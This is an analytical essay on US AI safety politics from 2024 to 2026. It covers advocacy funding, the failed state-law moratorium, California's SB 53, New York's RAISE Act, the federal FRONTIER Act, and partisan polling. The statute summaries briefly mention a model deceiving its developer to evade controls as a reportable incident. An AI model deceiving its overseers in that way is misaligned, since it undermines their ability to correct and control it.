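Coefficient Giving had made one large public grant to a 501(c)(4) in this field, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. By comparison, it gave nearly $40 million in 2025 to MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers. *Stop donating to AI safety research* counted 158 grants from Coefficient's fund for advanced AI that year, only three of them for policy work. A reader named five more policy grants of over $1 million each, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security,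 and the writer admitted that the count relied on a poor method, searching for the word "policy". All eight recipients appear to be 501(c)(3)s or projects of one. Coefficient was paying for a fair amount of policy work in 2025, but no large new grant to a lobbying group is publicly known.

Coefficient had also narrowed the range of groups it supported. The post cites Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who wrote in January 2025 that Coefficient had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. One was the Foundation for American Innovation, which Dean Ball rejoined after working on Trump's action plan. One might have expected a funder worried about polarisation to keep those ties.

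Coefficient hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after rejecting CAIP, and the former colleague said it was open to funding an organisation to train advocates. Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, gave MIRI $10 million, about half of what the colleague thought all direct advocacy received in a year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund took more risks, supporting CAIP more than once as well as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In 2025, however, it announced that it would place limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Longview advertised for a specialist in American AI policy in June 2025 and told CAIP that it would consider the group again if it survived. Longview lists no grants to 501(c)(4)s, but it does not publish most of its grants.

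80,000 Hours' 2026 post *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that the campaign that stopped a federal moratorium on state AI laws relied on philanthropists' support, but that lobbying was still badly underfunded. It compares the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from the AI industry. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one group against a whole industry whose members want different things, but adding the other safety groups would not come close to closing it. The post also describes a loss that better-funded lobbyists might have prevented. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries such as China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it from the final defence bill.

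The post therefore urged individuals to give to 501(c)(4)s, and mentioned one adviser's view that gifts to candidates and political committees did even more good. Small donors had limited options because ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Another group on the post's list had started with $20 million from Anthropic, a company that such groups want to regulate. That gift equalled the former colleague's estimate for a year of direct advocacy.

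Much more money may follow from Anthropic's employees, since the company went public in November 2026. Leicht had warned earlier in the year that these new donors would find only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington, most of which thought alike. The donors could then either give those groups more money than the groups could use well, and provoke a backlash, or keep their money.

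## The fight over state AI laws, May 2025 to mid-2026

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. State legislatures were by then the most likely source of binding safety rules in the United States, so the moratorium threatened most of what safety advocates could still hope to win. The campaign against it brought them allies they had lacked during the fight over SB 1047, but a year later those allies made it harder for them to accept a deal.

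### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The House version would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. It offered no federal rules in their place, although Congress typically provides them when it overrides state laws on a new technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The House passed the whole bill by one vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

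Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but requires every provision to affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium if every Democrat joined them.

State officials of both parties objected first. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May. The youth group Encode publicised a letter from 260 state legislators representing every state, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. The legislators wrote about children, older people targeted by scammers, and hospital patients. On 27 June a group of Republican governors wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the House Judiciary Committee later included their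 letter in a hearing record.

Unions and child-safety groups also opposed the moratorium, as did populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who distrusted large technology companies. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it an immunity bill for those companies. Even Anthropic, a frontier developer, objected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI could change the world within two years and that ten years was far too long to stop states from acting.

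Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the decisive senator. Her state had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on both subjects, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Child-safety campaigners and Bannon's allies attacked the compromise, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so early on 1 July.

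Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it. Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost Blackburn's support, and other supporters had no reason to defend a provision that was about to fail. Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed it throughout, but Blackburn is the only senator whose change of mind is easy to trace. She said she wanted to protect children, artists and conservatives, and did not give catastrophic risk as a reason.

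Safety groups did useful supporting work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) analysed state laws in five areas, including children's safety and government use of AI, to show which ones the moratorium might void. This gave other opponents specific laws to defend. But no public evidence shows that a safety group persuaded a particular senator, and the most effective arguments came from people with other concerns.

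### What California and New York passed

The vote left states free to legislate, and California acted first. In June 2025, the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 recommended that the state begin by making developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

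SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights and manage internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. The law bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

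New York's legislature had passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to SB 1047 in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after its sponsors agreed to bring it close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 sets, and the power to issue detailed rules. Large developers must also file information about their ownership with the state.

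| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing very dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
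| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The largest concession was to let companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept. SB 1047 set a limit on that risk, while under SB 53 a company must publish its decision and keep to it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives xAI, Elon Musk's company, as an example of how little this can require. xAI complied by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in brief and general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that other developers provide. In 2026 Illinois legislators went further and passed SB 315, which requires independent audits.

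### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators discussed sparing state laws on children's safety and transparency. Congress left preemption out after state officials and the public objected again.

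Trump had declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and on 11 December he acted without Congress, signing an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national rule, as the free-market legal foundation WLF (2026) recounts. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

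A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By then, AI companies and safety advocates were both raising money for super PACs, partly because of the dispute over preemption.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state laws before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's new model Mythos had convinced her to act. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that Congress had to decide how to govern AI because somebody would govern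 it anyway.

The draft offered advocates several things that Biden's order and the state laws had not secured:

- Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety frameworks, as in California, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations.
- Every six months, a licensed private inspector called an independent verification organisation would check whether a developer had complied and whether its precautions were adequate.
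- CAISI would finally have a statute behind it, with $100 million a year for three years and authority to license the inspectors.

In return, states would lose the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They could still regulate how people and companies used AI and enforce laws that applied to every kind of business.

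Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the federal version would be much stronger than the state laws it copied. Under the Illinois bill, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by causing the least trouble. Under the federal draft, CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an inspector's licence, and the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which would address the problem with xAI. Bullock also saw weaknesses in the draft. It left unclear what would happen if an inspector found a company's precautions inadequate, and it protected whistleblowers only when they reported a violation of federal law. Much would depend on Lutnick's Commerce Department, which might not treat the work as a priority, and CAISI's authority would expire after three years.

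The draft is also evidence about Leicht's warning in early 2025 that state-level wins would barely affect the most advanced AI and would give opponents bad examples to cite. He was largely wrong about narrow laws. Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so a state law had become a model for Congress. No well-known case has emerged of SB 53 driving a start-up away, which is unsurprising because its main duties fall on very large companies. But xAI's framework suggests that the law has had little direct effect on some developers, which is partly what Leicht predicted. His warning fits Colorado's broad law better. The legislature replaced a wide-ranging law on algorithmic bias, which businesses had fought, with a more lenient one. The original law came mainly from concern about discrimination, so the damage to safety advocates was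 limited.

### Why safety groups rejected it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state days before the draft came out. Carson, its president, said the draft would turn the existing state laws from a minimum into a maximum. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its federal rules were too weak to justify overriding the states. Advocates had found it far easier to pass laws in the states than in Congress, and the draft would have closed that route during years when they expected AI to become much more dangerous.

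The groups also feared that preemption would reach further than its sponsors intended. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm may require training it differently, so a court might find a child-safety law preempted as regulation of AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) makes this argument about laws on hiring, discrimination and artists' likenesses as well.

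Bullock thought the fear was justified. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but courts have usually looked at what a state law does rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to void parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about state laws on children's chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also found the line between development and deployment hard to draw, though it described the preemption as far narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

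ARI's claim that the draft contained "no substantive requirements for model safety" was too harsh, because twice-yearly inspections and daily fines are substantial duties. Bullock's doubt about what would follow a bad inspection does give the criticism some support.

The wider coalition quickly joined in. ARI released a letter against the preemption clause from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. On 18 June, over 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but argued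 that Congress could pass those separately at any time. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), a civil rights leader objected that the sponsors had left out protection against discrimination.

### Whether a blocking coalition can bargain

Leicht thought this reaction exposed a problem with the alliance of 2025. In "The Flood" (July 2026), he wrote that the alliance was excellent at stopping laws because it ranged from Democratic activists to the populist right, but that its members agreed on little else. Unions and child-safety groups would never give up state laws on their own issues in exchange for rules on frontier models, so safety groups that depended on them could not easily make that deal either.

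Leicht believed the safety groups had also chosen to oppose an early deal because they expected Congress to have to offer better terms as voters grew more worried about AI and states passed more laws. He called both choices reasonable but objected that nearly every prominent group had made them. He was especially critical of ARI's advertisements, which did not mention the draft's safety provisions. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. A politician who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the coalition about labour or copyright might conclude that any new proposal would bring similar treatment.

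Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. Its defeat therefore did little direct harm, and his argument depends on how other politicians will react, for which he had no direct evidence. But ARI's own paper supports his description of the coalition, since it discusses civil rights, labour, children and artists before frontier risk.

No safety group appears to have answered "The Flood" directly. ARI had already written that it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just because it fell short of what ARI wanted, and that it often welcomed gradual progress. Bullock thought the draft was harmful overall as written, but warned that without a law, officials would keep improvising restrictions on AI models case by case. He expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the bill or stay neutral if its sponsors limited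 preemption to the subjects the federal rules covered.

On 21 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan announced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which did much of what Bullock had suggested. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the new version.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
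| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Inspection of safety practices | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years; somewhat smaller ones have a simpler compliance audit |
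| Power to stop a model | None specified | The commerce secretary may suspend development or use if catastrophe is imminent |
| Deception by a model as a reportable incident | Not included | Included, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| CAISI | Own statute and $100 million a year | Left out; a new under secretary for AI security oversees the system |
| Whistleblowers | Limited protection | No provision |

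King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the narrower preemption to criticism of the draft. His account supports the safety groups' bet that waiting would bring a better offer. They refused the first offer and soon received one with stronger emergency powers and less preemption. But they lost the funding and legal status for CAISI that Leicht had wanted since 2024, and the preemption became permanent.

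The groups reacted less uniformly to the new bill. King quotes Encode's Nathan Calvin calling it "meaningfully better" and Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some revisions but opposed others. He said states would lose their powers immediately, while the market of private inspectors would take years to develop. He added that, unless the government intervened, developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it.

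So the safety groups could bargain, at least through public criticism, and they did not all want the same terms. Leicht's harder question is whether their allies would let them accept a deal. The FRONTIER Act makes a deal easier for those allies to accept because it preserves state laws that protect minors and most rules on how companies use AI. Unions and child-safety groups would therefore lose less from a deal than they would have in June. Congress has not yet tested their position with a vote.

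### Where the bill stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, formally introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The House referred it to its commerce and science committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had listed no further action by early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their own AI bill.

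Neither chamber appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

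## Did closeness to the Biden administration make the gains fragile?

The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, but Biden issued his 2023 executive order alone, and his successor revoked it. Advocates had been close to people who helped write the order, and some critics think this closeness explains why so little of it lasted. Public records and the people involved confirm many of the ties. Showing that the ties caused the reversal is much harder, because other causes would have produced a similar result.

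### What the documents show

Coefficient Giving funded some of Washington's AI advisers. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon fellows were working at three federal departments, on two congressional committees and in four Senate offices, including those of Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

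A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest, because Coefficient had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Coefficient replied that it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon said it did not screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. But in August 2022 Coefficient had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it expected no particular worldview. Coefficient probably hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, but no published document shows it telling a fellow what to put in a bill.

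Jason Matheny's career links several of the organisations involved. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Coefficient between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND, a large think tank. In September 2023 he also joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

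The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added details from records the paper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While at the White House, Matheny used the 1970 law to bring in Ben Buchanan, another senior member of CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic subsequently supported. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, had invested in Anthropic in 2021.

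These records show how Buchanan got his job and who paid him. The government reimbursed Georgetown, so taxpayers bore the cost. The records don't show that Coefficient or Anthropic asked for the chip limits, and the Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

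RAND had the most direct connection to Biden's order. Coefficient gave it $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, cited reports that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that included the reporting duty. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate. RAND said it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. Either way, people whose employer received safety money helped with the part of the order that safety advocates cared about most. Cruz inferred that they did so to benefit large AI companies but gave no direct evidence of that motive.

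Some of this work reached both parties but stayed out of public view. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, told other policy groups that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the groups to keep the proposal off the public internet. RAND said he did so because it was unfinished, but such requests made it easier for critics to describe the whole network as hidden.

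Anthropic's hiring created another link after Biden left office. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* named four former Biden officials who worked for the company or advised it: Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Elizabeth Kelly and Benjamin Merkel. Kelly had been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Chhabra testified to the Senate as Anthropic's head of national security (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). But Pirate Wires reviewed the careers of 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks. Hires made in 2025 can't have shaped an order signed in 2023, although critics could still cite them.

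### The attacks of October 2025

Cruz began attacking these ties before the election. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* describes his July 2024 letters to four agencies about AI fellows whose salaries came from outside government. White House officials made similar accusations in October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53.

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had written that companies were growing very powerful systems that they did not fully understand. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In other words, he accused the company of bending regulation to its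 own advantage by making it too expensive for start-ups to compete. He also held Anthropic mainly responsible for the "state regulatory frenzy".

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped write the AI action plan, extended the charge from one company to the movement. He argued that effective altruists and the safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry at losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He said an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to impose laws on the whole country.

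Anthropic answered by stressing what it had in common with the administration. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He praised Vance's recent comments on AI and mentioned a $200 million defence agreement and Anthropic's support for the action plan. He wrote that Anthropic had hired Republicans as well as Democrats and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. He also wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early form of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

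The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer a later version of Sacks's complaint. In March 2026 MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, quoted him as saying that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. SB 53 requires no such approval, and in 2023 Clark had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". But Matheny and Alstott had both recommended licensing, so some people in the wider network did want what Sacks described.

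Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said, and that the company and the White House disagreed about the technology itself. Politics made this disagreement harder to discuss. When Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company, Sacks called him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and said it had chosen to present itself as the administration's enemy. The White House might therefore have disliked the company even if it had hired nobody from Biden's staff.

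### Four explanations for the reversal

Cruz argued most thoroughly that personal and financial ties discredited the cause. He named the donors, the grants and the jobs, and concluded that AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside". A Republican who accepted this would distrust a safety proposal because of who was behind it. But in his letter to RAND, Cruz devoted at least as much space to censorship and called the order's standards "woke", so he would probably have opposed the order whoever had drafted it.

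Green-Lowe, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, put more weight on how advocates got the policy enacted. He had advised them to insist on sponsors from both parties for every bill they endorsed, but an executive order has no sponsors. In a forum exchange in mid-2025, one commenter argued that Biden's adoption of safety ideas had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition to ideas that had been fairly neutral. Another doubted that the opposition would last, because Republicans seemed only weakly opposed to whatever Biden had supported. Green-Lowe agreed with the second commenter, saying that the Republican staff he met, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn Trump's position.

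He also thought the order had been a bad trade because it would have reduced the danger only slightly, since it could not block a release. Going around Congress also made it harder to win the stronger laws that had to follow. The other side of the exchange reasonably answered that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon and that some advocates believed time was short. A duty to report bad results might also push a company to improve them. In April 2024, RAND's own researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and had recommended more permanent legislation.

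Others blame investors who allied themselves with Trump. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that Sacks, who complained of regulatory capture, had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against SB 1047, gave the clearest account of an investor's grievance. He said in December 2024 that Biden's officials had warned his team not to fund AI start-ups, because they planned to limit the technology to a few large companies under government control. Sacks repeated this in March 2026 and added that the officials responsible now worked for Anthropic, according to another MRC Free Speech America report. Andreessen was recalling private meetings, but his account would explain why investors wanted a different government.

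The last explanation is that AI would have divided the parties anyway once voters cared more about it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how a small group of specialists can manage an issue quietly for years until a crisis or campaign draws in the parties. Gun control, for example, was mainly a question of public safety until the National Rifle Association changed its purpose in 1977. In a 2026 forum discussion, one reader similarly expected AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever effective altruists had done, and thought advocates should delay public attention and quietly pass useful laws in the meantime.

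The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ties discredited the cause | Republicans turn against safety policies when they learn who was behind them, and accept similar ones from other people | Republicans keep supporting policies that the network helped to shape |
| Biden acted alone | A new president undoes executive measures on many subjects, while policies with Republican sponsors do better | Republicans reject measures that their own side helped to write |
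| Investors drove the reversal | The White House opposes costly rules even when Republicans propose them, and Republicans far from the White House are friendlier | The administration adopts rules that its investor allies oppose |
| Salience would have divided the parties anyway | The parties move apart as voters pay more attention, even on subjects that safety advocates never raised | Attention rises and the parties stay close |

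### What happened in Congress

Both parties worked on AI together in Congress until the end of 2024. House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which agreed on 85 recommendations. In the Senate, the Republican Todd Young co-sponsored the Democrat Maria Cantwell's bill to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Cruz saw the bill as an extension of Biden's approach and tried to replace it with a ten-year ban on anything like Biden's order. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that no other senator supported him, and that Young was "happy to call it something else" to get the bill passed.

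Newspapers had been writing about Horizon and RAND since late 2023, so other Republicans could easily have learned about them, but they did not join Cruz. This weakens the view that the ties discredited the cause. Young's offer to rename the bill suggests that its association with Biden was a greater obstacle than its contents.

Cooperation declined after Trump returned. Republican leaders did not renew the task force, and Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said the debate had "become rapidly partisan", according to *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026). In June 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 per cent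 took the opposite view to the majority.

By contrast, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found the average Republican and the average Democrat close on safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, and national security. Its scorecard rated every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (enthusiast). The party averages were far apart only on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. The parties still differed somewhat on national security, where Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

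NOTUS gave each member one label for their overall view of AI, so a member's view of data centres could decide the category. It also covered only about half of Congress, and members who speak up about AI may hold stronger views than those who don't. When the reporter asked members to check their labels, so many Democrats objected to "critical" that about a dozen moved to "mixed". Newsweek covered all members and separated the subjects, but an average can hide an even split within a party. Both studies relied on interpretations of public statements. Together they suggest that the parties disagree more about the AI industry than about safety rules.

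*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on LessWrong, looked for a narrower concern. One AI model collected members' statements and another scored them, a method the post calls noisy. It lists ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders as taking AGI seriously. It describes nine of the Democrats as showing at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the Republicans, one of them only "maybe". Most of the other Republicans worried about losing a race with China. So members of both parties may expect very powerful AI, but the fear that it could escape human control is more common among Democrats. Newsweek's broad safety category could easily hide that difference.

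Recorded votes are limited evidence of Republican support for safety duties on frontier developers. The Senate's 99–1 vote concerned state powers, and the House's 409–2 vote for the Take It Down Act concerned intimate images published without consent. Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on the duties themselves, so a Republican can support them in a poll or press release without having to defy the president.

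The actions of state politicians provide some evidence for the investor explanation. Republicans had helped lead the fight against the moratorium, and in spring 2026 the Texas Republican Angela Paxton defended states' right to pass AI laws against the White House's plans, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The White House was opposing laws that Republicans wanted, which neither ties to Biden nor his authorship can explain. But many of these Republicans were defending laws on children or fraud, and might have been less willing to fight for rules on catastrophic risk.

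### What voters think

Polls show far less division among voters than NOTUS found in Congress. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that majorities in both parties want more regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first and what they thought of Trump's AI policy.

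| Share of each group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Feel more anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Disapprove of it | 86% | 50% | 18% |

The parties were seven points apart on putting safety first but 68 points apart in disapproval of Trump's handling of AI, so voters seem to be divided over the president rather than the policy. An unusually high share of Republicans, 42 per cent, had no opinion on his handling of AI, which fits Green-Lowe's impression that Republican staff were waiting to see what Trump would do.

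Two concrete measures, a federal AI agency and a government test for developers, also had strong support in both parties, according to *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Agreement weakens when a question mentions a trade-off. In a Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

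Voters do not clearly favour either party on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that 42 per cent trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40 per cent Democrats, a gap within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. If voters had come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause because of its links to Biden, polls should be more consistent about which party benefits.

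AI quickly became a higher priority for the public. Navigator Research found that 7 per cent of Americans put it among their top five priorities for Washington in December 2025. The share rose to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. Most Republicans still wanted more regulation by then, which is some evidence against the idea that attention alone divides voters. But 21 per cent is well below the 61 per cent who chose inflation, and the parties could move apart later.

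Timing is a bigger problem for the salience explanation. Liccardo complained of partisanship in the spring and NOTUS published its count in June, both before most of the rise in public concern. Congress had already divided when few voters ranked AI high among their concerns, so attention from voters can't have been the main cause, although attention from lobbyists, donors and the White House might have been.

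### Which explanations the evidence can't separate

People from the network helped draft Biden's order, and the next president could revoke it, so its revocation doesn't establish whether the ties or the legal form mattered more. But Trump revoked it along with dozens of measures on other subjects, which favours Green-Lowe's account, because he needed no special objection to Coefficient's grants. The administration also kept the AI Safety Institute's testing work under a new name, which points the same way.

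Chip export controls are a better test of whether ties to the Biden administration made the gains fragile. Buchanan's role in the original controls is among the best-documented links between the network and a Biden policy, yet many Republicans in Congress still wanted to tighten the controls. When Trump loosened them, Nvidia's commercial interests probably mattered more than where the policy came from.

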